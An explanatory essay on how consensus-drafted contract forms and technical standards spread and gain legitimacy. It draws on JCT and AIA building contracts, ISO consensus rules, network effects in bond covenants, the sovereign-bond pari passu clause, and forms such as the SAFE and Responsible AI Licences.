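# How consensus-drafted standard contracts and technical standards gain adoption and legitimacy

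## What are consensus-drafted forms and standards?

When a home owner in England hires a builder for an extension, the two may sign a printed contract before work starts that neither of them wrote. The text comes from the Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT), which has published contracts for the British building industry since 1931. In JCT's *Home Owner Contracts*, the two parties fill in the work, the price and payment schedule, who will apply for planning permission, and the builder's access to the site. The version for owners with no architect or other consultant suits small jobs at an agreed lump sum. A catalogue entry for JCT (2021) lists earlier editions from 1999 and 2005.

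The owner and the builder have used a standard form, a contract text written in advance for repeated use by many parties. Lawyers often call its reusable wording "boilerplate". Legal definitions vary on who writes the terms. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law, defines standard terms as provisions prepared for one party's general and repeated use, which that party then uses without negotiation. Trans-Lex's *Scope of application; definition* (2016), an entry in an online collection of principles of international business law, expressly adds terms that "a third party" prepared, as in the home owner's case.

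Parties in much of the building trade alter the printed text, so "without negotiation" is too strict a description there. A February 2026 contract document based on a JCT (2024) minor works form carries the notice "Amended from published version" and a demand for a comparison document. The notice lets a builder who already knows the published form go straight to the changes.

A technical standard is a published specification of how a product, process or organisation should perform or be tested. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the term more narrowly. Its definition, as reproduced by the health-data standards group HL7 UK, requires a standard to be based on consensus, to be approved by a recognised body, and to supply rules, guidelines or characteristics for "common and repeated use". Many specifications in daily use would not meet the consensus requirement.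 ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) acknowledges that private standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose, though they do not follow the disciplines of formal international ones.

Forms and standards have repeated use in common. People who are mostly absent from a given transaction write the text once, and thousands of others then avoid writing it again. They differ in how they bind. A contract binds the owner and the builder because they signed it. A technical standard has no signatories, and it gets its force from somewhere else:

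- Markets: a bolt maker follows the common screw thread because customers want bolts that fit their nuts.
- Contracts: a railway orders steel rails and names a testing specification in the order, which the steel maker must then meet.
- Law: a government writes the standard into its regulations.

Yates and Murphy, in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, describe an early case of standards becoming law. In the 1830s, boilers on American riverboats kept exploding. Scientists and engineers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes and published boiler standards in 1836. The standards were voluntary until 1852, when they became legal regulations. More recently, the cover of a draft ISO/IEC guide, *Recommended practices for standardization by national bodies of ISO and IEC* (2018), reminds reviewers that national regulations may one day refer to the draft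 standards they review.

### Who writes them

Sometimes one party to a deal writes the terms, as car makers do when they buy from their suppliers. In *Boilerplate*, Ben-Shahar (2005) ranks these contracts among the most important form contracts ever drafted, judged by the money at stake. His study of them with James White found that car makers use several methods to keep negotiation from starting, which protects their profits.

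A trade association may write a standard contract on behalf of one side of an industry. In Britain, the Federation of Master Builders, a builders' association, publishes its own contract for domestic building work, according to Planning Signal, an online guide. The contract may be fair, but no body representing home owners had to agree to it.

JCT publishes jointly drafted forms, which are standard forms that bodies representing the opposing sides of a deal have negotiated. It has seven member organisations and a council of 47 representatives, who sit in five "colleges": clients and local authorities, consultants, contractors, specialists and subcontractors, and the Scottish building industry. New forms and amendments come from the colleges. The practice is older than JCT. JCT's *Our History* traces it to a 1903 form that the architects' institute sanctioned and two builders' bodies agreed.

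States also draft standards. Yates and Murphy write that in the nineteenth century, diplomats worked with scientists and engineers on treaties that set mandatory telegraph standards, because governments regarded the telegraph as a government matter.

Most industrial standards come from private organisations that resemble the joint body more than the other three. They grew out of the committees of engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. Engineers fill their technical committees, and many work for firms with a stake in the result. The early standardisers argued about whether to allow this. Some feared that these engineers would serve their employers, while others thought that engineers of high reputation could rise above their employers' interests. A more pragmatic camp pointed out that firms were unlikely to adopt a voluntary standard if the product's makers and buyers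 had no part in writing it. The pragmatists largely won, and standards bodies developed rules on voting and balance to limit the bias that the first group had feared.

### Why good drafting is scarce

Writing a good form takes time, skill and experience of what goes wrong, but copying one takes minutes. Ben-Shahar therefore calls a boilerplate contract a public good, which others can copy freely, and expects too few people to write one.

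Suppose a better building contract costs £100,000 to write and saves £50 on each of 20,000 jobs. The industry would save £1 million, ten times the cost, but a contractor with 200 of those jobs would save only £10,000. Its rivals could also use the text as soon as they saw it, so no contractor of that size would pay for the work.

In *The Role of Nonprofits in the Production of Boilerplate* (2006), Kevin Davis, a law professor at New York University, observed that nonprofits, above all trade associations, produced a great deal of American boilerplate, but scholars had studied only profit-seeking firms and the state as producers of contract terms. The American Institute of Architects, for example, had been distributing contracts since 1888. Firms often cannot capture all the benefits of their drafting, and the state may lack the competence to write for the varied needs of commerce.

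Davis gives four reasons why it should matter that a nonprofit drafts a form. A nonprofit's mandate may lead it to consider benefits and costs that a firm would ignore. Some nonprofits can credibly assure prospective users that a form is worth using, which raises demand for it. Davis pairs this with an ability to attract other users, which makes sense because a builder has more reason to learn a form that owners and architects will also use. Nonprofits also find it easier to recruit volunteers, so an experienced lawyer or architect may draft without pay. Finally, they receive favourable tax treatment.

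Davis offers this as theory. He notes that no ready source records how often parties use terms written by nonprofits, so he gauges the scale of the nonprofits' role by how many organisations draft such terms and how large their catalogues are. The public-good problem is also milder than it would be for a pure public good, because copyright and software licences let a publisher charge for a form, and private firms do market "model contracts" at a profit. JCT itself sells most of its home owner forms and gives away only the repair and maintenance contract.

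A trade association has good reason to consider benefits to its members that a single firm would ignore, but much less reason to consider costs to the people its members contract with. Its nonprofit status may therefore explain why a standard form exists, but not what would make the form fair to both sides. Joint drafting is one possible source of that fairness.

### What counts as consensus

Standards bodies use a weaker and more exact test for consensus than the unanimous agreement the word often means in ordinary speech. The *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026) are the common rulebook for the committees of ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission. They define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important section of the interests concerned, reached through a process that seeks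 to take account of all parties' views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

Opposition to a trivial point does not prevent consensus, and neither does a complaint that the objector drops. To be "sustained", an objection must appear in the minutes of a meeting, conflict with the committee's general view, and keep the support of an important part of an affected interest. One pump maker's objection to a test method would probably not count as sustained, but an objection shared by all the water companies probably would.

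ISO/IEC leave it to the committee's leadership to decide, case by case, what the "concerned interests" are and whether opposition is sustained. If it is, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they may record it and carry on with the work. Objectors have a right to be heard and a right to appeal. A text can therefore be approved as a consensus document while a group that everyone admits is important still opposes it. JCT's test was once much stricter. Before the reforms that followed the Latham Report, a government-commissioned review in 1994, all nine of JCT's constituent bodies had to agree before a form could appear under its name.

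ISO/IEC also call consensus "a necessary condition" for international standards that people will accept and widely use. This may be true of texts that nobody has the power to impose, but it cannot be true of all shared texts, because car makers' purchase terms are very widely used and their suppliers did not help write them.

### Endorsement, adoption and legitimacy

The ISO/IEC sentence combines acceptance and use, but it is better to distinguish endorsement, adoption and legitimacy. Endorsement is an organisation's public statement that it approves a text or recommends its use. Adoption is actual use in contracts, products or company practice. Legitimacy is the belief of those affected that a text deserves to be followed.

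Endorsement is the easiest to observe but often the least informative. Build UK's *Updated JCT Home Owner Contracts* (2015) reported that the 2015 edition had received the Plain English Campaign's Crystal Mark, an award for clear writing. The award is good evidence that an owner can follow the text, but it doesn't show how many owners sign the contracts or whether builders think the terms are fair.

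A text can also be widely distrusted despite having an organisation's backing. Around 1900 an American committee on iron and steel recommended specifications for testing rails. Its chairman, William Webster, had added many steel makers to the committee to help get the specifications into use. Critics called them the "Manufacturers' Specification" and thought them too lenient. According to Yates and Murphy, Webster replied that the engineers from outside the steel industry had been too busy to come to the meetings.

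Standard terms can be widely adopted without legitimacy. Consumer contracts, for example, routinely send disputes to arbitration, rule out class actions and limit the seller's liability. In *Insurers as Contract Influencers*, Hoffman and Swedloff (2025) call such terms "omnipresent" and note that nobody reads them. Their interviews in the liability insurance industry show that insurers also help refine the wording, out of the customer's sight. Progressive legal scholars have attacked these terms for decades, as the paper also records, but the terms have kept spreading.

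Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner, and Jason Johnston in a separate paper, disagree with the critics. In Ben-Shahar's summary, they argue that one-sided terms look worse than they are, because a firm that cares about its reputation enforces a harsh clause only against customers who try to cheat it. Ronald Mann, writing about credit cards in the same symposium, found that one-sided terms continue to burden debtors. Whichever view is right, the number of people bound by a clause is poor evidence that they think it fair.

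A form can also be seen as legitimate without being adopted. An owner may think the JCT form fair and still hire the builder without a written contract, because the job is small and the builder is a neighbour.

People may accept a text written by strangers because people like them, or people who represent them, helped draft it. JCT bases much of its claim to legitimacy on this participation. When a contractors' group joined about 79 years after the founding, JCT spoke of "a fair balance between the parties who use them". Legitimacy can also come from how the drafters reached their decision. A manufacturer with no seat on an ISO committee may still trust a process that requires the committee to answer every comment and lets objectors appeal.

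The third source is results, since a text that works may earn respect whoever wrote it. Ben-Shahar describes Michelle Boardman's argument that in some industries it is reasonable, even desirable, for nobody to read the boilerplate, because its purpose is to keep the meaning of the words stable. In insurance, for example, a policyholder who neither helped write a clause nor read it can still benefit if its meaning is settled before a claim arises.

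ISO/IEC adopt six principles for international standards that a World Trade Organization committee laid down. These principles draw on all three sources. "Openness" concerns who may take part, "transparency" and "impartiality and consensus" concern procedure, and "effectiveness and relevance" concerns results. The other two, "coherence" and the "development dimension", deal with overlap between standards and with the position of developing countries, which often cannot afford to send anyone. The rail committee had a similar problem on a smaller scale. According to Webster, engineers from outside the steel industry had seats on the committee but did not attend.

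## Why does a form spread, and does it need consensus?

A company about to issue bonds can pay its lawyers to write terms that fit its business, or it can adopt wording that hundreds of other companies already use. The shared wording may suit the company less well, but it has advantages that come only from common use. In the 1990s two American law professors, Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner, worked out what those advantages are and when they lead people to keep using bad terms.

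### Learning and network benefits

Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, separate the benefits of a contract term's past use from those of its future use. Past use provides a learning benefit because earlier users have run into the drafting errors, courts have ruled on whether the term is valid and what it means, and investors have some idea of what it is worth.

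Kahan and Klausner give the example of a company with a complex group of partly owned affiliates, which must decide which one gets a business opportunity that several could take up. If the company wrote its own rule into its charter, it would have to pay for the drafting, risk a mistake, and not know whether a court would uphold the rule or whether the stock market would price it correctly. If the charter doesn't include a rule, the general rule of state law applies, along with the past cases on it. They count this default rule as a standard term too, because so many companies operate under it.

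A network benefit comes from other people's use of the text while the contract is running. If a dispute arises in ten years, the company will easily find lawyers who know the term. Analysts will be able to price its next bond issue, and courts will go on interpreting the term as business changes. Owners of video recorders benefited in a similar way when more people bought one, because more films came out on tape.

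If every other company dropped a term tomorrow, its last user would keep the old court rulings but get no new ones, and investors would gradually forget what the term meant. Learning benefits flow only from earlier users to later ones, while all current users give network benefits to each other. Because nobody is paid for providing either, Kahan and Klausner see no reason to expect a market to reach the right amount of standardisation. A term may outlive the conditions that made it sensible, or a poor term may become standard at the outset and remain so. A term that suits most companies may also attract others that would do better with a different one. Kahan and Klausner think most standard terms work reasonably well, but they argue that one has to look at a term and its history before concluding that it became standard because it was good.

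### When switching pays

Suppose 100 firms use form A and someone publishes a better one, form B. Each firm's benefit is the quality of its form, 10 for A and 13 for B, plus 0.1 for every other firm using the same form. With everyone on A, each firm gets 10 plus 99 × 0.1, or 19.9. With everyone on B, each would get 22.9. All 100 firms would gain from switching together, but the first to switch would fall from 19.9 to 13.

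A firm's better choice depends on how many others have moved. If *k* of the other 99 firms are on B, a firm gets 10 + 0.1(99 − *k*) by staying on A and 13 + 0.1*k* by moving to B. Moving is better when 0.2*k* exceeds 6.9, so at least 35 others must have moved.

| Other firms already on B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| 34 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| 35 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| 70 | 12.9 | 20.0 |
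| 99 | 10.0 | 22.9 |

A coalition can therefore move all the firms to B, which no single firm can do. If 36 firms switch on the same day, each has 35 partners on B, and none has a reason to go back alone. Each of the other 64 then gets 16.6 by following and 16.3 by staying, so they switch too, and everyone ends up at 22.9.

The 36 still take a risk, because each gets 16.5 on the day they move, 3.4 less than before, and they recover the loss only if others follow. A coalition would need 71 members to be better off even if nobody followed. A smaller one has to make followers likely, perhaps by including a firm that others watch.

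Past learning raises the threshold. If decades of court rulings add 2 points to A, and those points remain however many firms leave, a firm benefits from moving to B only once at least 45 others are on it. A coalition can also choose the worse text. If everyone starts on B, a bloc of 66 firms with some outside reason to prefer A could move there and bring the rest along, even though A is worse for all of them.

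The example leaves out the fact that both sides must sign a contract. If the 36 firms are all builders, owners may still refuse to sign form B. Recruiting the coalition from both sides of the deal avoids this problem, and this is probably the best argument for joint drafting based on network benefits. The argument is weaker where one side can insist on its form, or where both sides already trust whoever wrote it.

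### Evidence from corporate bonds

The American takeovers of the 1980s let Kahan and Klausner study a new contract term as it became standard. When a company borrowed heavily to pay for a buyout or restructuring, its existing bonds suddenly became riskier. *Event Risk* (Crabbe, 1991) examined investment-grade industrial bonds associated with major capital restructurings between 1983 and 1988. By August 1989, rating agencies had downgraded 10 per cent of them to speculative grade.

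Companies began to offer "event-risk covenants", promises that protect bondholders if such an event happens. When Crabbe wrote, over 40 per cent of recently issued investment-grade industrial bonds had them. He estimated that the covenants may at first have cut borrowers' interest costs by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, so companies had reason to care about these terms.

Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, analysed how the covenants evolved. If only a company's own circumstances mattered, its choice of wording would not depend on what other companies had used, or on what it had used in an earlier issue. Learning and network benefits would lead companies to adopt common wording, and switching costs would lead a company to keep the wording it had used before. The study found "moderate to strong support"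 for the hypotheses that both switching costs and learning or network benefits were present.

It also found that underwriters, the banks that sell new bonds to investors, significantly influenced which terms companies chose. An underwriter works on many bond issues and can carry wording from one to the next. In the example of the 100 firms, an underwriter would be a single adviser influencing many of them. Kahan and Klausner's 1996 article credits investment banks with limited coordination of this kind and law firms with none.

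The wording that emerged was not clearly good. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* (Ahdieh, 2006) notes that Kahan and Klausner considered two standard features of the covenants suboptimal: the remedy, which let bondholders sell their bonds back at face value, and a trigger that depended on a decline in the bond's rating. The underwriters' influence is therefore evidence that a central party can help a term spread, but much weaker evidence that the term will be well designed.

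The study covers one kind of covenant in one period, and its finding of learning *or* network benefits does not show how much each contributed. Kahan and Klausner had also suggested in 1996 that wording might converge because standard terms protect lawyers from blame. Clients can seldom judge a contract when their lawyer drafts it, and they judge the lawyer later by how things turned out. A standard term usually has a narrower range of outcomes than a tailored one, so a cautious lawyer may prefer it even when the tailored term would be better for the client on average. Kahan and Klausner made no claim about how common this was.

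Ahdieh doubts that network benefits alone can keep rich and well-advised parties using a poor term. Such parties can afford to introduce an alternative, and competing sets of standard terms exist in some of their markets. He adds an explanation based on bargaining. Negotiators are in conflict but also want to reach a deal, and each has reason to doubt what the other says. Whether a party proposes the usual term or departs from it signals what kind of party it is. The usual term also gives both sides an obvious place to stop haggling, which Ahdieh calls a "focal point", after the economist Thomas Schelling.

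A focal point doesn't have to be fair as long as it is conspicuous. Ahdieh argues that parties can create focal points to gain an advantage, and that concerns about take-it-or-leave-it contracts may then arise even between parties of equal strength. This helps explain one-sided forms, since the drafter doesn't need to win each negotiation if the other side already treats the form as the normal place to start.

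### The clause that lawyers would not change

Network benefits should make people slow to abandon a mediocre term, but less slow to abandon one that has become dangerous. Sovereign bonds, which governments issue to borrow from investors, provide a test. Nearly all of them contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on an equal footing"), which states that the bond ranks equally with the government's other unsecured foreign debts.

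The pari passu clause has a recognised meaning in a company's bond. If the company goes into liquidation, holders of equally ranked debt share what is left in proportion to what it owes them. But a country cannot go into liquidation, and Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010) write in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* that no one really knew what the clause meant in a government's bond, and that eminent practitioners had long admitted this.

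In 1996 Peru agreed new repayment terms with many of its creditors. Elliott Associates, a fund that had bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, refused them. In 2000 it persuaded a court in Brussels that the equal-ranking clause entitled it to a proportionate share of any payment Peru made to the others. Peru settled because it feared defaulting on its restructured debt. Most people in the field thought the court had misread the clause, but the ruling gave creditors in any future crisis a reason to hold out, since those who accepted reduced payments might see part of that money go to those who refused.

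The obvious fix was to add a sentence saying that the clause does not require proportionate payments. Gulati and Scott (2013), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, found that more than 90 per cent of the contracts issued after the ruling contained no attempt to clarify the wording. They used contract data and interviews, and the wider project interviewed over 200 sovereign-debt lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. The interviewers asked why lawyers hadn't changed the clause, given that most people think the court got it wrong.

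About two dozen of the most senior lawyers mostly answered with stories about where the clause came from. In the most common story, nineteenth-century governments set aside customs duties or mining revenue for particular lenders, and the clause stopped them from doing so to the detriment of other lenders. In another, which some lawyers quietly called a "dark secret" of the profession, lawyers had copied the clause from corporate bonds without much thought when governments returned to the bond market in the late 1980s and 1990s.

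Weidemaier and colleagues checked the stories against contracts from almost 200 years. Each story had some truth, but none adequately explained the clause. Lawyers also appeared to tailor other terms quite often, which contradicts the idea that they copied everything blindly. That makes it harder to explain why they left the clause unchanged when a court had just turned it against their clients.

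Gulati and Scott blame the structure of the modern big law firm. Financial pressure to keep up a high volume of deals creates conflicts that discourage innovation, and the lawyers who do the drafting mostly don't see them. For example, a lawyer who stops to redraft a clause might delay the client's bond sale, while the benefit would come only if the country defaulted, perhaps twenty years later. Gulati and Scott thought that none of the existing theories of why terms persist, including those based on the benefits of standardisation, could explain their findings.

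Later events suggest that this was too dismissive of the network account. From 2011, courts in New York also read the clause in favour of holdout creditors, this time against Argentina, which eventually had to pay them several billion dollars to settle. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) found that meaningful revisions began to appear only in late 2014. By then governments had issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected wording.

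Shortly before the change, the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published new model wording for the clause (August 2014), and the board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) endorsed the use of a modified clause (October 2014). The association published its wording after what CIGI's *Sovereign Bond Contract Reform* calls "an extensive consultative process". According to the IMF's *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019), 86.9 per cent of new international sovereign bond issues from October 2014 to October 2018 had a modified clause.

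Law firms still depended on a high volume of deals in 2014, so their structure cannot by itself explain the timing. A common text would explain it much better, because it let governments act together. Gulati and Scott have since given more weight to the difficulty of acting alone. In *Contractual Landmines* (2024), they and Choi write that a party changing a standard term on its own worries that the market will react badly, so individual lawyers are unlikely to act unless they can coordinate with others. The model text should not get all the credit, because the Argentine litigation had also made the old wording look far more expensive than it had after the Brussels case.

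An earlier change in the same market followed a similar course. Choi and Gulati (2004), in *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, studied sovereign bonds issued from 1995 to early 2004, when the market was moving away from requiring every bondholder to agree to changes in payment terms. They found evidence that standardisation may lead parties to adopt terms they do not necessarily prefer, and that change came through an "interpretive shock". Mexico was the large issuer that made the change in New York in 2003, and "everyone else followed", according to Credit Slips' *ICMA CACs v. 2.0* (2014), a post on a law professors' blog. With the *pari passu* clause, however, a few other Latin American governments had already revised their wording before Mexico filed papers for bonds with the new text in November 2014. For this clause, a published text seems to have been enough for some governments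 to begin making the change without a leader.

Governments that saw less danger in the old wording were less likely to replace it. English-law attorneys told IMF staff that English courts were unlikely to interpret the clause as requiring proportionate payments. This seems to be why some English-law bonds, including some from Pakistan and Russia, lacked the new wording. Drafters evidently considered how the clause would affect them as well as how many others were using it.

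Lawyers have kept other terms long after anyone could say what they were for. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014) describes the common "successors and assigns" provision as no more useful than the *pari passu* clause. Choi, Gulati and Scott call a term like this a "black hole". *Black Hole Apparitions* (2017), Bernstein's response to their article, explains that in their view a black hole forms when lawyers repeat the words by rote, random variations creep in, and neither courts nor industry institutions confirm what the words mean. A drafting committee that publishes guidance on its own form could supply some of that confirmation, which common use alone cannot provide.

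For their 2024 article, Scott and colleagues examined a random sample of current sovereign bonds and found seventeen kinds of irregular wording that one party might exploit in a default. Every bond in their data contained some wording that favoured the government and some that favoured activist creditors. Some of the irregular wording looked deliberate and some looked like error. They also interviewed 31 experts, whose explanations conflicted. Some said, for instance, that lawyers negotiated the changes carefully, while others said there was little time to negotiate wording.

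The paper's explanation is based on who negotiates the contract. The government's lawyers do most of the drafting. Investment banks nominally represent the future bondholders, but their main interest is in selling the bonds, and a default may be decades away. So the creditors' representative has little reason to read the contract as a creditor would. A joint committee could have the same weakness, because having representatives from each side protects the text only if they care how it performs.

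### Terms that sellers can learn about

A government's lawyers may never find out how a clause works in a default, whereas a software company that offers a warranty starts learning how it works as soon as customers make claims. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler argue in *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts* that this kind of learning affects which terms sellers revise. A seller learns what a warranty costs by offering it. If it disclaims the warranty instead, it saves that money but never discovers whether the warranty would have been worth offering.

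Their model has two periods. The warranty is worth an amount *v* to customers, who will pay that much more for the product. It costs the seller either a low amount *c*<sub>L</sub>, with probability *p*, or a high amount *c*<sub>H</sub>, and *v* lies between the two. Leaving aside the cost of departing from the law's default term, a seller that thinks only about the first period should offer the warranty if

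*p* > (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *v*) / (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>).

Suppose the warranty is worth £6 to customers and costs either £2 or £12, with equal probability. The formula gives a threshold of 0.6, and *p* is only 0.5. The expected cost is £7, so the seller would lose an average of £1 per sale, and a seller considering only one period would disclaim the warranty.

If there is a second period, the seller should offer the warranty. It still expects to lose £1 per sale in the first period, but it learns what the warranty costs. If the cost is £2, it keeps the warranty and makes £4 per sale in the second period. If the cost is £12, it drops the warranty and loses nothing more. The second period is therefore worth £2 on average, and the expected gain over both periods is £1.

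Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler tested the idea by tracking the software licences of 264 firms in 114 markets from 2003 to 2010. In their preliminary results, sellers were more likely to revise terms that offer a chance to learn. Sellers whose contracts included such terms at the start were also more likely to revise them than other sellers.

Learning could produce this pattern, but so could imitation. A seller with an unusually generous warranty may drop it because its rivals don't offer one, without having learned anything from claims. A seller also learns mostly from its own experience. It sees what a warranty costs in repairs and refunds, but when it disclaims the warranty, customers bear the losses, few of which appear in its accounts. One-sided drafting can therefore improve a form for the drafter year after year while making it worse for everyone else. A joint committee can draw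 on both sides' experience, but only if its members bring it with them.

### Spreading without the other side's agreement

A form can spread without consensus, as car makers' purchase terms do. Three recent forms also spread, or became available across a market, although the other side of the deal had not negotiated them. In each case, something different took the place of a coalition of both sides.

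#### The SAFE: a trusted sponsor

Y Combinator, an American company that invests in and advises very young start-ups, published the SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity") in 2013. An investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. Start-ups had often used convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Unlike these loans, a SAFE normally carries no interest and has no repayment date, which helps the founders. No association of investors agreed on the text, but it has become a very common contract for a start-up's first fund-raising in the United States.

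Drafters can rarely obtain intellectual property rights in contract language, but a well-known form can still bring them clients or goodwill, so a business may have reason to write a contract and let competitors use it. Coyle and Green (2020), in *Contract as Swag*, compare such contracts to the branded water bottles that companies hand out at conferences. Their example is the KISS ("Keep It Simple Security"), a rival start-up contract that the investor 500 Startups offered as a free download to improve its reputation. This incentive is another way around the public-good problem that Davis described, and it does not require a nonprofit.

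Coyle and Green also separate the creation of a form from its dissemination, which they think scholars have neglected. They cite the sociologist Mark Suchman, who observed that even technically superior innovations can disappear if they lack "strong, visible, and well-connected champions".

The wish for a good reputation explains why both contracts exist, but not why the SAFE became so much better known than the KISS. Both were free and had a memorable name and a sponsor. Y Combinator's advantage was probably the number and standing of the companies it backed. It also invests through SAFEs, so its start-ups have already used the form when they look for more money. Each new group of start-ups resembles the coalition of 36 firms, and investors who want shares in them have a reason to learn the contract whether or not they like the terms.

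#### Verisk's exclusions: a central supplier

Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it released exclusions for generative AI. An insurer can add one to a business's general liability policy to remove cover for certain claims arising from the use of generative AI. The businesses that stand to lose cover did not have to agree to the wording.

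Insurers already build their policies on the same supplier's forms, so a new exclusion fits into documents that their staff and lawyers know. The supplier also handles much of the filing with state regulators. An insurer can therefore exclude generative AI more cheaply with the shared wording than with its own, and it can expect other insurers to use the shared wording for the same reason. When the exclusions were introduced, they were likely to bring network benefits but offered almost no learning benefits, since no court had yet ruled on how broadly the new wording applies.

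The exclusions are optional, so their release shows that insurers can use them but not how many do. They may also be slow to improve, for the reason Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler give. An insurer that covers AI claims learns what they cost, while one that excludes them has to rely on what it hears from others.

#### Responsible AI Licences: a platform's menu

Responsible AI Licences allow people to use and modify an AI model but forbid certain uses, such as unlawful discrimination. Developers first proposed them in 2018. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow, Cambo and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 40,000 software and model repositories, the online folders where developers publish projects, had adopted them by the end of 2023. Models released with this type of restriction include the language models BLOOM and Llama 2 and the image generator Stable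 Diffusion.

Many of these developers published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where an uploader can choose a licence from a menu that includes several Responsible AI Licences alongside ordinary open-source ones. Picking one takes seconds, and the uploader doesn't have to draft anything or consult a lawyer. A licence that isn't on the menu would take more effort to use, even if it were better.

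The licences also spread with the models. Stable Diffusion's original licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on its use restrictions. Thousands of hobbyists adapted the model, and many of their repositories carry the licence because the original did. The figure of 40,000 is therefore good evidence of adoption, weaker evidence that adopters chose the licence on its merits, and weaker still that users obey the restrictions.

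McDuff and colleagues also found that developers had adapted the clauses for different purposes. They argued for more standardisation, because varying restrictions could confuse users or weaken the licences' effect, but wanted to leave room for special needs in fields such as medicine. A menu of clauses can make a family of licences popular without making their wording uniform. If a court ever interprets a restriction in one of these licences, users of another may learn little from the ruling.

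#### Where no one has that reach

Y Combinator, Verisk and Hugging Face could each reach many users with one decision. Much of the building trade has no one in that position. A home owner may hire a builder for an extension only once, and most builders are too small for anyone to copy their contracts. A form supported by both sides' associations can give owners and builders a reason to expect each other to accept it. The first firms to leave form A had no such reason. But either association can also withdraw its support, as the main American contractors' association did when it stopped endorsing the architects' form.

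## What happened when US contractors stopped endorsing the architects' form?

In 1888 the American Institute of Architects (AIA) published the Uniform Contract, a standard form for an owner and a contractor to sign. Builders had some part in the AIA's early forms. AIA Contract Documents' *Company Facts* shows an old form from a joint committee of the AIA and the National Association of Builders. That association was short-lived, and a committee of architects now drafts the forms.

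The AIA's best-known document is A201, the general conditions, which set out what the owner, contractor and architect must each do during construction. A shorter agreement records the price and dates of each job. Subcontracts often refer to A201 too, so one text can govern most of the firms on a site. The AIA published its first general conditions in 1911, and the 2007 edition was the sixteenth, according to the AIA's *A201–2007 General Conditions of the Contract for Construction*.

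### A form that architects write

Members of the AIA's Documents Committee must be licensed architects, though some work for building companies or developers. Cobleigh (2019), the AIA's own counsel, writes in *The 2017 AIA Changes* that the AIA appoints members from a mix of regions, firm sizes and kinds of practice, and that they usually serve for ten years. The committee revises A201 once a decade. It asks owners, contractors, subcontractors and lawyers for comments, and representatives of two insurance companies take part in its meetings.

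One of the committee's principles is to assign each risk to the party best able to control it or protect against its cost, and to the owner if nobody else can. Who applies this neutral-sounding principle can affect the result. If a drawing contains an error that a careful builder might have noticed, an architect and a builder may well disagree about who was best able to control the risk.

Others can comment on A201, but architects approve the final text, so the form is not jointly drafted. For about 50 years, it had the closest substitute for joint drafting, an endorsement from the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association of more than 32,000 firms. The endorsement let contractors infer that their own side had read the text and could accept it.

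Hancock and Contreras (2026), in *Who Speaks For an Industry?*, date contractors' dissatisfaction with the forms to the 1970s, when AGC and others claimed that the AIA's contracts unduly favoured architects in assigning responsibility and liability. After the 1997 edition, owners complained that the AIA had neglected their views. According to Professional Roofing's *Separate corners*, the AIA answered that owners had taken a less active part in the revision than others. The 2007 edition shifted the terms in favour of owners and against contractors.

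### The vote

In October 2007 AGC's 600-member board voted unanimously not to endorse the new A201. AGC complained in a letter to the AIA that the text "significantly shifts risks to General Contractors" and others outside the design profession (quoted in the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's newsletter, *Construction Law Report*, 2007). AGC's chief executive, Stephen Sandherr, criticised the text's "command-and-control approach" in an announcement reported by the New York Real Estate Journal (2007).

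AGC objected to several new terms. The 1997 edition let a contractor ask at any time for evidence that the owner could pay. Under the 2007 edition, once work had begun, the contractor could ask only if the owner missed a payment, if a change materially altered the price, or if the contractor put a reasonable concern in writing. AGC also objected to a harsher penalty for contractors who failed to supply a schedule of the documents they would send for approval, and to a new indemnity for hazardous materials that a contractor brought to the site and mishandled.

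AGC objected to the architect's authority, but it had endorsed earlier editions in which the architect always made the first decision on a dispute. The 2007 edition was the first to let the parties name someone else. The architect's authority therefore can't explain why AGC refused to endorse the form in 2007 and not in 1997. Better explanations are that contractors lost terms they had won in 1997 and that AGC now had another form to recommend.

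### The rival form

About three years earlier, the associations planning that form had asked all publishers of construction contracts to hand their intellectual property to a new nonprofit, which would publish a shared set of documents. The AIA declined. Its counsel, Suzanne Harness, told the trade magazine ENR (2007) that the proposal was risky for anyone with a successful programme, and that it was hard to see the value of "a monopoly, if you will". The organisers later relaxed the terms, but the AIA still wasn't interested.

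The others went ahead under the name ConsensusDocs. ENR reported 23 associations behind the project, while the launch announcement in ACHR News' *Industry Associations Release Consensus Construction Contracts* (2007) gave the number as 20. The associations planned to release more than 70 documents on 28 September 2007, two weeks before AGC announced its refusal. The AIA released its new A201 on 5 November.

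The core members of the coalition agreed to stop publishing their own forms, invest in the joint ones and share the profits. The AIA suggested that this money explained AGC's refusal to endorse its form, but AGC insisted that it objected to the terms. The AIA also had a financial stake, since contracts were an important source of its revenue. AGC had consulted its chapters and an advisory group of owners for more than three years before the vote, but for much of that time it was also helping to write the competing form.

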